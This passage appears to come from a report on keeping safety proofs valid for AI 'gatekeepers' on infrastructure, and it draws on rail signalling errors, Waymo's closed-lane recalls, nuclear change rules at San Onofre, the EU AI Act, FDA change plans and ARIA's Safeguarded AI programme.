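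A run-time monitor might have done better. On the night before the crash, the interlocking registered C as reverse while C was clamped in the normal position. It also registered A and B as back in position almost as soon as they started to move. A monitor given data on the clamp, or on how long the points usually take to move, could have raised an alarm about four hours before the train left.

Britain's strict rules for signalling work date from the 1988 Clapham Junction collision, which killed 35 people and injured 484 after a loose wire left by a technician led to a false signal (RAIB, *Report 19/2018*, 2018, the chief inspector's statement on Waterloo). RAIB worried that the industry was forgetting why the rules existed, and recommended better training and closer monitoring of whether staff followed them. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2022), a letter from the rail regulator, lists all three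 recommendations as implemented.

### Who decides that a change is significant

European railways share a procedure for deciding how much scrutiny a change needs. Regulation 402/2013, which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, covers technical, operational and organisational changes. It applies to the "proposer", usually the company making the change, as ERA, the EU's railway agency, explains. Unless a national rule settles the matter, the proposer first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria. The last column applies these criteria to a hypothetical corrected battery model for a grid gatekeeper.

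| Criterion | What the proposer considers | Corrected battery model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The worst credible outcome, given other safeguards | The gatekeeper approves a discharge that damages equipment |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or the company | Low for a new setting, higher for a new type of inverter |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Low if one value changes |
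| Monitoring | Whether the company can watch the changed system and step in | Difficult for responses to rare faults |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back | Easy to restore the old file, but it may no longer match the battery |
| Additionality | Recent changes that were each judged not significant | Many small corrections may add up to a new model |

If the change is not significant, the company follows its own safety procedures and keeps a record of its reasons. If it is significant, the company must carry out the regulation's full risk assessment, and an independent body assesses both the process and the results. According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced by Lexploria, this need not involve the national safety authority, though other EU laws sometimes require its approval. The independent body has no veto under the regulation. The company decides how to respond to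 the body's report, but must justify any disagreement in writing.

SafeCap's developers did this exercise for their own tool. They judged that using it alongside the existing manual checks was not a significant change, but that replacing those checks would be, because the method was new, the change was complex and a missed error could be disastrous. Both judgements look reasonable, but an outsider might have asked whether human checkers would become less careful once they knew that SafeCap would check the data too.

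One fair criticism is that the company deciding whether a change needs an independent assessment would also have to pay for the assessment and wait for it. The company usually chooses the assessor too. But it also usually knows its equipment best, and no authority could examine every replaced cable. A regulator can use the written record to challenge a decision later, but by then the change may have been in service for months. Nuclear operators and AI companies make similar decisions about their own changes.

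For a gatekeeper, the automatic test suggested earlier for data centres could settle the routine cases by comparing each change with the proof's assumptions. Someone outside the company could then review the rest. Neither this test nor the European one would have caught the wires at Waterloo, because nobody declared them as a change. To find them, someone would have had to compare the terminals in the relay room with an accurate drawing before the first train ran.

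## Driverless cars at unexpected road closures

Railways treat an undeclared change as a breach of procedure, but temporary changes are routine on city roads. Crews close lanes overnight, police direct traffic by hand, and drivers have to adapt. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, twice halted freeway driving across the United States after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction.

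An AI does control a driverless car, but nobody has proved its driving safe against a formal specification. The case therefore gives only indirect evidence about gatekeepers, though it shows how an AI's model of the road can go wrong and how regulators respond.

### Map, sensors and permitted conditions

A robotaxi of this kind stores a detailed map of lanes, ramps, speed limits and traffic lights. Its world model consists of this map and a part that predicts how nearby vehicles and people will move. The car observes its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company also defines the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places and weather conditions in which it may drive.

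The domain is the closest match to a safety specification, but it covers only where and when the car may drive. A full specification would also need driving rules, such as staying out of closed lanes, and an order of priority for when rules conflict.

These parts can fail separately. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo explained that on faster roads a car might correctly detect a flooded lane but only slow down when it should stop. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a final remedy. It changed the domain and the world model in this way because it could not yet correct the behaviour.

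Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a later recall involving a car that followed a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a truck blocks the view, so the car's model has to include the last instruction as well as the present scene, much as a model of a data centre has to count recent voltage dips.

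### Two freeway halts in one year

| Date in 2026 | On the road | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned works in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricts freeway driving in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo halts all freeway driving the next day |
| 8 June | | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
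| 16–29 June | | Waymo installs new software and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a coned-off closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | |
| 10 November | A car uses the shoulder to try to pass police who are holding back traffic | |
| 11 November | | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
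| 17 November | | Waymo pauses freeway rides in other states too |
| 19 November | | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The spring dates come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. American Bazaar (2026) adds that the April restriction applied only to Phoenix. For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the federal filing, which describes the 6 November update as a way to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three cars entered a closed freeway lane three days after that update.

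Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. By 30 November it had not found a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other recall was for hand-directed traffic, and Waymo had finished installing a fix for it on 6 November.

*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that, before the November pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. The company could therefore withdraw from freeways and keep running on city streets. A grid gatekeeper could similarly restrict its AI, for example by forbidding it to use the batteries on one rural line until engineers had corrected the model. Such a restriction is quick, and it works even if nobody yet understands the fault, as long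 as someone has correctly identified where the fault matters.

### How a closure reaches a car

Driverless cars can receive news of a closure in several ways. For instance, road agencies in the United States can publish closures in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which any company's computers can read.

| Source | How the car learns of the closure | How it can be late or wrong |
|---|---|---|
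| City or state permits | The agency approves the works in advance, and the company marks them on the map | Crews start early, overrun or move to another lane; an emergency repair may begin before anyone issues a permit |
| Shared work-zone data | The company's computers read the agency's feed and steer cars away | The feed may give planned times that nobody has confirmed on site; some agencies publish little or nothing |
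| Other cars in the fleet | One car meets the cones and reports them | The first car gets no warning; a car that fails to recognise the closure has nothing to report |
| The car's own sensors | The software recognises signs, cones or workers | Traffic may hide them; at 60 mph, a car reaches cones 150 metres ahead in under six seconds |

The cars failed in different ways in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The Phoenix roadworks were planned, yet the cars reached the ramps and failed to recognise the closure signs. Waymo's remedy included better advance information about closures. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones, which the recall report attributes to failing to recognise the roadworks "and/or" giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect map and perfect sensors would not have prevented this, because the software ranked the dangers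 wrongly.

Using several sources helps less when they tend to miss the same closures. If each of the four sources missed one closure in ten and their errors were unrelated, all four would miss only one closure in 10,000. But an agency may build its data feed from its own permits, and the other cars run much the same software as this one. In the worst case, the four sources amount to two, which would both miss one closure in 100. At Burlingame, for example, if the three cars arrived a few minutes apart, a report from the first could have kept the others out, but only if the first had detected its mistake.

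The sources will also disagree. Treating an open lane as closed usually causes a detour, while treating a closed lane as open can send a car towards people working there. A gatekeeper should therefore accept a closure reported by any one credible source, and require stronger evidence before it treats the lane as open again. A permit's planned finishing time would not be enough, because crews overrun.

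Refusing to proceed is harder on a road than on a grid. A car that suddenly stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, and a rule that only forbids entering a closure does not cover a car that is already inside one. Waymo's June software slowed cars when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and the company also arranged more help from remote staff. A formal specification would need similar rules for getting out of a state that the car should never have reached.

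### Who approves an update, and who can stop the cars

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo can install new software or a new map without NHTSA's approval. It also owns every recalled car, so it can update them without waiting for customers. Two internal bodies made the main decisions in the spring. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and chose a recall a week later.

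Waymo reported the June recall on the 12th, according to a letter from NHTSA, and began installing the new software on the 16th. The version of the recall report NHTSA received on the 17th described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. The amended report of 2 July described what the software did, but by then the cars had been returning to freeways for a week. Waymo may have given regulators more detail in private, but the filings record no outside approval of the fix before the cars began returning.

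This arrangement is faster than the one for North American power plants, where the owner supplies a model and a separate transmission planner accepts or rejects it. Speed matters when a fault puts road workers in danger. But the company that earns money from freeway rides also decides whether its correction is good enough for those rides to resume.

NHTSA mostly checks driving software after its release. An update may have introduced the fault that let Waymo cars pass school buses with flashing red lights, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) ties the fault to software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 until a corrected release on 5 November. In November 2026, a year after the correction, NHTSA began investigating whether it had failed to stop the cars from passing the buses. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according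 to Claims Journal.

California can act sooner because driverless cars need permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's two permits, for driverless testing and public service. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after corrective action for those in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order applied only in California, but Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway rides elsewhere about six days later.

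### What evidence should restore permission

Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before the department will lift the restriction. The department's public statement sets no numerical test, and the autumn's record suggests that choosing one would be difficult.

Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, even if the update of 6 November had changed nothing, three days without an incident would have followed about half the time. Two weeks without one would have followed only about 5 per cent of the time, and would have been reasonable evidence of an improvement. These estimates assume that the amount of freeway driving was steady and that incidents were independent, which is doubtful for incidents because several cars can enter the same closure.

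The published accounts do not give the total number of closures the cars encountered, so the rate of incidents is unknown. Eight incidents would be a poor result from 100 closures and a much better one from 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an entry. The software would have to stay the same throughout, and the closures would have to resemble those the cars will meet later, including badly marked ones.

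The cars can't gather this evidence in driverless service while they are off the freeways, but Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports. A specialist can take over before a car enters a closure, and engineers can record what the software was about to do. Engineers could also replay the earlier incidents in simulation to check whether the update corrects known mistakes, though closures unlike any in the recordings would need new tests. A grid operator could similarly test a corrected gatekeeper by letting it judge real commands for some weeks while people still made the final decisions.

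### A good average and a changed road

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did.

Those figures bear on whether replacing human drivers with robotaxis reduces injuries overall, but they give little information about closures. An incursion without a collision does not count as a crash, so even a later comparison that included the autumn would leave out all eleven closed-lane incidents. The absence of collisions in those incidents also does not show that incursions are harmless. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been a 9 per cent chance that none of the eleven resulted in one.

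A fleet's average crash rate can hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet's rate of serious crashes is 95 per cent lower than that of human drivers on ordinary miles, but 100 times the average human rate on the one mile in 10,000 that leads past an unexpected closure. Its overall rate would still be 94 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Road workers would bear much of the risk at closures because they spend whole shifts beside them.

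For a similar reason, Bian and Abate's bound on model error has to hold in every state the system can reach. A gatekeeper's developers would need to report its record separately for recently changed roads or parts of a grid, and make the gatekeeper restrict the AI wherever that record was too short. The California DMV made roughly this distinction when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets.

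## Which changes an operator may approve alone: nuclear plants and European AI law

Waymo could install new driving software without asking a federal regulator, whatever the software changed. An American nuclear plant must compare each change to its equipment or procedures with eight written criteria. It may make the change on its own authority if the change meets none of them, and otherwise needs approval first. The European Union's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices let a developer describe future changes at the start, so that the first assessment covers them. A gatekeeper's operator would need some procedure of this kind, because a grid model changes too often for a regulator to approve every edit, and some edits are too important to leave to the operator.

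### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant's final safety analysis report sets out its safety case, describing the equipment, the accidents the plant must withstand and the calculations showing that it would. A gatekeeper's equivalent would be its world model, safety specification and proof together. The rule on changing a plant, 10 CFR 50.59, covers any change that affects a function described in the report, how the plant performs that function, or the evaluation showing that it will work. Editing a calculation can therefore count as a change even if the plant itself stays the same.

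According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that would:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
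4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety report describes

A change also needs an amendment if it alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits and requirements in the licence. The NRC reviews each amendment request, notifies the public and offers a chance to ask for a hearing.

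The eighth criterion is the most relevant to software. An operator may alter an element of an existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. For a gatekeeper, adjusting one step of a power-flow program would count as altering an element, and replacing the program would count as switching methods, even if every battery and line stayed the same.

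The NRC adopted these criteria in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), a revision meant to clarify which changes need approval. Operators had been requesting amendments for many changes that hardly affected their plants. An NRC advisory committee worried that the eighth criterion would still allow no departure at all, and recommended the words "a minimal departure". The final rule omits those words, although "essentially the same" leaves some room for judgement.

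The regulation gives no number for "minimal" either. CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* gives a counterpart, for plants licensed under Part 53 of the same regulations, that relies more on calculated risk. Among other conditions, a change must not make a sequence of events risk-significant if it was not already. A gatekeeper that already calculates the probability of breaking its specification could apply a similar test automatically, as long as the model behind the calculation was right.

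The operator must write down why each change it makes without an amendment did not need one. It sends the NRC brief summaries at least every 24 months and keeps the records of equipment changes until the licence ends. NRC inspectors check a sample, usually after the work has started or finished.

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) explains that the operator must first establish, under separate rules on design control, that a change is safe. The eight criteria then determine only whether the NRC has to approve it in advance.

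### New steam generators at San Onofre

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators for both reactors at its San Onofre nuclear plant. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls contain the reactor water, which is radioactive.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators with tubes of a more corrosion-resistant alloy. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of a team sent to investigate the failure, explains that this alloy conducts heat less well, so the tubes needed at least 10 per cent more surface area. Mitsubishi increased the number of tubes to 9,727 in each generator, packed them more tightly and removed a central support.

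Edison concluded that the generators did not need a licence amendment. According to Dean's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, it did request amendments to related technical specifications, including the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes, and the NRC approved these in June 2009. The NRC therefore reviewed part of the project in advance, but the amendments did not cover the new design as a whole.

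On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3 had operated for 11 months, one of its tubes began to leak about 75 gallons a day. The licence allowed up to 150, and the estimated dose to a member of the public was less than a millionth of the annual limit. But Edison inspected the generators and found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other. Eight of the 129 tubes it pressure-tested failed. Two tubes in Unit 2 had similar wear.

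Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. Edison announced on 7 June 2013, before the NRC had decided, that both units would close permanently. The new generators had been part of a $670 million overhaul, according to KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review*.

### What the design model got wrong

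Steam and water flowing across a tube can make it vibrate. Above a critical speed the vibration can grow rapidly, which engineers call fluid-elastic instability. They guard against it by calculating

stability ratio = flow speed / critical speed

and keeping the ratio below 1. In Mitsubishi's calculations it never exceeded 0.5, which seemed to leave plenty of margin.

The flow speeds came from a Mitsubishi program called FIT-III. The NRC team compared FIT-III's results with those of another program, ATHOS, for the one tube that all the analyses covered.

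| Calculation | Peak flow speed |
|---|---|
| Mitsubishi's FIT-III, used for the design | 2.5 m/s |
| NRC's ATHOS model | 5.2 m/s |
| Mitsubishi's ATHOS model | 5.6 m/s |

A tube might have a calculated stability ratio of 0.5, based on a flow speed underestimated by the same factor. With all else equal, the corrected ratio would be between 1.04 and 1.12, leaving no margin.

NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), a later inspection report, found that Mitsubishi had not properly adjusted FIT-III's speeds for tubes arranged in triangles. Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned the program's results and suitability but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi's consultants had also raised concerns, but the company did not rigorously evaluate all of those concerns.

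FIT-III had been declared fit for this use in a validation report. Mitsubishi showed the NRC team comparisons with 1986 experiments at a French test facility, but the team did not receive enough information to tell whether the comparisons were adequate. Mitsubishi had multiplied FIT-III's speeds by 1.5 and presented this as extra caution, but the team found that the multiplier was needed just to match test data. Mitsubishi had not tested a mock-up of the San Onofre design.

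Even with the correct flow speed, the design analysis would not have addressed vibration within the plane of the tubes' curved tops. Designers across the industry controlled sideways vibration and assumed that this would also control in-plane vibration. San Onofre was the first known case in which it did not. The ATHOS results also could not explain why Unit 3 wore so much faster than Unit 2, since they applied equally to both. The NRC team suspected that manufacturing changes had left a looser fit between Unit 3's tubes and their supports. A proof based on the shared design would not have covered that difference, just as a grid model can omit a setting that only one plant has.

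### Did Edison need permission?

NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation in 2009 and found no problems. The 2012 team agreed that Edison had properly reviewed the major design changes, but questioned how it had handled two changes of method. One was a switch from the stress-analysis program ANSYS to another, ABAQUS. Edison had treated this as altering an element of the existing method. The NRC considered it a change to a different method, so Edison should have addressed whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this purpose. The NRC classed the violation as minor because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have required its approval.

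After questions from Congress and public interest groups, the NRC's inspector general investigated the matter. The resulting report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), concluded that there was "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" in 2009, as quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. According to Dapas and colleagues, the inspector general also found that Edison's initial screening did not mention changes to at least 14 methods in the safety report.

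The safety report itself left out many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Edison had submitted six updates in a decade, and NRC staff had documented reviews of only two. Since the criteria involve comparing a change with the safety report, an outdated report makes the comparison less reliable.

NRC officials disagreed about whether an amendment was necessary and whether it would have helped. Elmo Collins, a former head of the regional office, called the generators "basically unlicensable" in hindsight, according to a news story reposted by Copswiki. More of the interviews appear on a blog, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014). The former regional administrator says reviewers would have questioned a design limit that let steam fill 95 per cent of the space at some points, when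 no other plant went above 90. A former head of reactor regulation says the rule was never meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that about 53 plants had replaced steam generators under it. A third manager reviewed the documents and could not tell from them whether Edison had needed an amendment.

Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was adequate. Edison's evaluation could not have taken account of a design error that nobody had recognised, and the NRC had separately cited Edison for failing to verify the design. The recorded violation also concerned programs for calculating stress, including ABAQUS, while the design error came from the program for calculating flow, so flawless paperwork on ABAQUS would not have corrected the flow speeds.

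This is a good defence of the eight criteria, but it doesn't address Collins's point that an amendment would have brought in reviewers who might have noticed how unusual the design was. Dapas and colleagues found that conditions inside the generators appeared to go beyond the industry's successful experience. They proposed that reviewers first compare a new design with proven ones, and examine its calculations in detail if it falls outside the range of those designs. A gatekeeper's operator could apply the same test by asking whether anyone has checked the model under conditions like those it will now predict.

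The inspections meant to back up Edison's judgement were limited. According to the interviews on the blog, the NRC's guidance allowed 350 hours for inspecting a steam generator replacement, with only about 60 for the design and the 50.59 review. The inspector assigned to Edison's evaluation was doing roughly his second inspection of this kind.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, pointed out that Edison had told bidders to design generators it could install without an amendment. NRC staff saw no problem with this because their guidance lets an operator redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. The guidance is reasonable if the criteria cover everything that matters. But it gives companies a reason to tailor the design and the argument to the criteria, and the reviewers who might spot a gap never see either in advance.

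The group asked the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment. In May 2013, a licensing board ruled that running Unit 2 under Edison's restart plan would itself require an amendment, partly under the eighth criterion (quoted in Atomic Insights' *FOE's manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors*). The commission set that ruling aside after the plant closed. Dean dismissed the group's petition in 2015 because of the closure, without deciding whether Edison had broken the rule.

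### Planned changes in the European AI Act

High-risk AI systems under the European Union's 2024 AI Act include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

A grid gatekeeper would fit the description of a safety component, but part of it might not count as AI. The EU AI Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and that could cover a small proof checker. An AI that builds the world model or searches for proofs would be harder to exclude.

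Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with those requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose.

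A separate provision covers systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A gatekeeper that updated its grid model from measurements might qualify. One whose engineers installed a new model by hand would have to rely on the general definition, which also exempts planned changes as long as the intended purpose stays the same.

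Providers of infrastructure systems assess the systems themselves, without an outside body, under a procedure the act calls internal control. The European Commission has the power to require an outside body later. National authorities can demand the documents and order corrections once a system is in use.

If an American plant finds that a change meets one of the eight criteria, the decision passes to the NRC, whereas a European provider that finds a change substantial has to assess the system again but still makes the decision itself. The provider could therefore write the list of planned changes, approve it, decide whether a new change was on it and, if not, carry out the new assessment.

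The act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider. A grid operator that bought a gatekeeper and added its own equations for a new kind of plant could therefore take on the seller's legal duties, though it might lack the seller's knowledge of how the proofs work.

The original act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The proposal needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree, so a company's deadline is the one in the act as amended, not the one in the 2024 text or the proposal. The date also affects older systems, because most high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin come under them only if their design later changes significantly.

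### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation provides a working precedent for approving changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. Once a plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

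The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, what data it will use, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new makes of scanner. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer could release a version to hospitals if it met both requirements, but not if it found only 93 per cent of the strokes, however well it did on other measures. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours too, it would have to submit a new application,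 because the plan covers only the original use.

Unlike a European provider of infrastructure AI, the manufacturer can't approve its own plan. FDA reviewers examine the plan together with the device and can reject a test that is too easy. But the manufacturer runs the tests later, so the arrangement still depends on its honesty and on inspections.

Some of this would be hard to copy on a grid. A manufacturer can collect thousands of scans with known diagnoses before it releases an update, but a grid operator can't cause a few hundred severe faults to test a new model. A device plan also mainly covers changes the manufacturer chooses to make. Other companies make many of the changes to a grid, so a gatekeeper's plan would have to specify how the operator learns of them and what the gatekeeper should do in the meantime.

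### A new type of battery

The nuclear rule relies on engineers being able to tell, when a change comes, how it compares with what the safety report already covers. Nobody has to predict the change. A plan approved in advance relies on the developer being able to predict the kind of change and choose a test that will catch a bad one. Both assumptions can fail, for example with a new type of battery.

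Most grid batteries use inverters that measure the grid's voltage and adjust their current to match. Suppose a gatekeeper has equations only for this type, and an owner wants to connect a 40 MW battery with a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and lets the current vary. With the new battery, the proven upper bound on the daily chance of a voltage violation rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in 10,000, still within the specification's limit of 1 in 10,000.

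Under a screening test modelled on the nuclear rule, the first question would be whether that rise is more than minimal. The rise is only 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms but 25% in relative terms, and the rule gives no way to choose between the two measures. The fifth and eighth criteria are more clearly met. The fifth applies because grid-forming batteries might start to oscillate against each other, a type of failure that the old proof did not cover. The eighth applies because the gatekeeper's five-minute model can't represent such oscillations, so engineers would need a different method of simulation. Meeting either criterion would be enough to require outside approval.

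The screening works only if someone recognises the battery as a new type. If an engineer enters it as an ordinary battery with unusual settings, the proof may still run and show almost no added risk. As with FIT-III's calculation, the result would be reassuring because the model left out the danger.

Suppose the transmission planner approved a plan for the gatekeeper at the start. The plan lets the operator add batteries of up to 50 MW each and 200 MW in total, if their equations come from an approved library, their models match recordings of real disturbances, and the verifier can prove the specification again.

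| Change | Screening when the change arises | Plan approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A 20 MW battery of a familiar type | Probably no outside approval | Allowed if the total stays within 200 MW and the tests succeed |
| The grid-forming battery, with its equations in the library | Outside approval for the first one | Allowed if the tests succeed |
| The grid-forming battery, with no equations in the library | Outside approval | Not covered, so a new assessment is needed |
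| A firmware change that nobody reports | Nobody applies the criteria | Nobody runs the tests |

The plan is faster when its predictions are correct. But a newly connected battery has no recordings of disturbances, so the plan needs an interim rule. Until there are enough recordings to test the battery's model, the gatekeeper could assume the battery will provide no support and require full reserve, as for an older plant without a detailed model.

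A plan also deals better with small changes that add up. The nuclear rule compares each change with the safety report as already updated for earlier ones, so the baseline shifts with each change. If each of 15 changes raised a risk by 5 per cent, and everyone accepted 5 per cent as minimal, the risk would roughly double without any single change needing approval. The European railway test counts recent minor changes together for this reason. The plan's 200 MW cap is a simpler way to limit their combined effect, because it stays the same when the operator adds a battery.

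A sensible arrangement would use the plan for familiar changes and screen all others, and the planner would decide any case the screening flags. The tests in the plan would matter more than the procedure. A plan for San Onofre that accepted any steam generator with a FIT-III stability ratio below 1 would have accepted the faulty design, whose ratio was 0.5. If the plan had also required a second, independent program to confirm the flow speeds, running ATHOS would have shown, before Edison installed the generators, that the speeds were more than twice as high as FIT-III had calculated.

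## The Safeguarded AI programme: versioned models and reusable proofs

Once a new battery is approved, by whatever route, someone has to update the gatekeeper's model and prove the specification again. If that takes months, the operator has to leave the battery idle or run it on an outdated proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government, has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build gatekeepers and software to keep their models and proofs up to date. The programme began in mid-2024, has since moved its main effort from infrastructure such as grids to cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

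### Version control for a world model

Dalrymple wanted world models and safety specifications to be kept under version control, as programmers keep their code. Version control stores each edit as a "patch", records who made it and lets users go back to an earlier version. Adding a new solar plant to the grid model would be a patch, and anyone could see which version of the model a proof had used. The software would also check proofs and return a counterexample or a useful error message if one failed.

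His plan also included a run-time monitor focused particularly on the facts the safety proof relied on, and a backup policy for when verification of the main AI failed. The backup would do the job less well but satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations.

More than 20 teams worked on the mathematics, according to Dalrymple's programme. ARIA asked them to define languages for models, specifications and proof certificates. This is difficult because infrastructure mixes several kinds of behaviour. A battery's charge changes continuously, a breaker is either open or closed, demand is partly random, and nobody can give a sensible probability for a contractor's next firmware update.

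Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gives more detail in the May 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis. Her planned database could require a proof with each edit and would recheck only what the edit affects. When two edits conflict, it would identify the constraint they break. Suppose one engineer raises a battery's maximum discharge to 40 MW while another lowers the rating of its only power line to 30 MW. Ordinary version control would accept both edits because they change different lines of text. Ammann's database would report that the battery can now overload the power line.

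She also wants each AI agent to work on its own copy of the database and share its edits later, so that thousands of agents can search for proofs without waiting for one another. That suits research, but a gatekeeper needs a single authoritative version. Otherwise it could approve a discharge using a copy that lacked the latest patch, much as the Enactor at AWS applied an outdated plan.

### From infrastructure to cybersecurity

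ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to adapt AI models to the gatekeeper's tasks. Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), he says AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. The money went to the programme's software tools instead.

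ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of work on applications and planned £8.4 million for a second about a year later. Dalrymple's programme has since dropped the second call, which was for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Projects from the first phase will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

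When it invited those projects, ARIA argued that defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works. Dalrymple adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology. This helps explain why Alibaba can correct its router models within minutes or hours, while a grid engineer may wait years for a fault that exposes an error in a model.

The programme also scaled back its political aims. Dalrymple had wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. He argued in 2024 that countries and companies would have good reason to cooperate if the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI during that time. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient.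 A utility would therefore have to adopt a gatekeeper for its own reasons, or because a national regulator required it.

ARIA changed course because of AI's rapid progress, not results from a grid, so none of this shows that a grid gatekeeper would fail. But the planned second phase would have been the programme's clearest opportunity to keep a proof valid while real infrastructure changed.

### What the grid work produced

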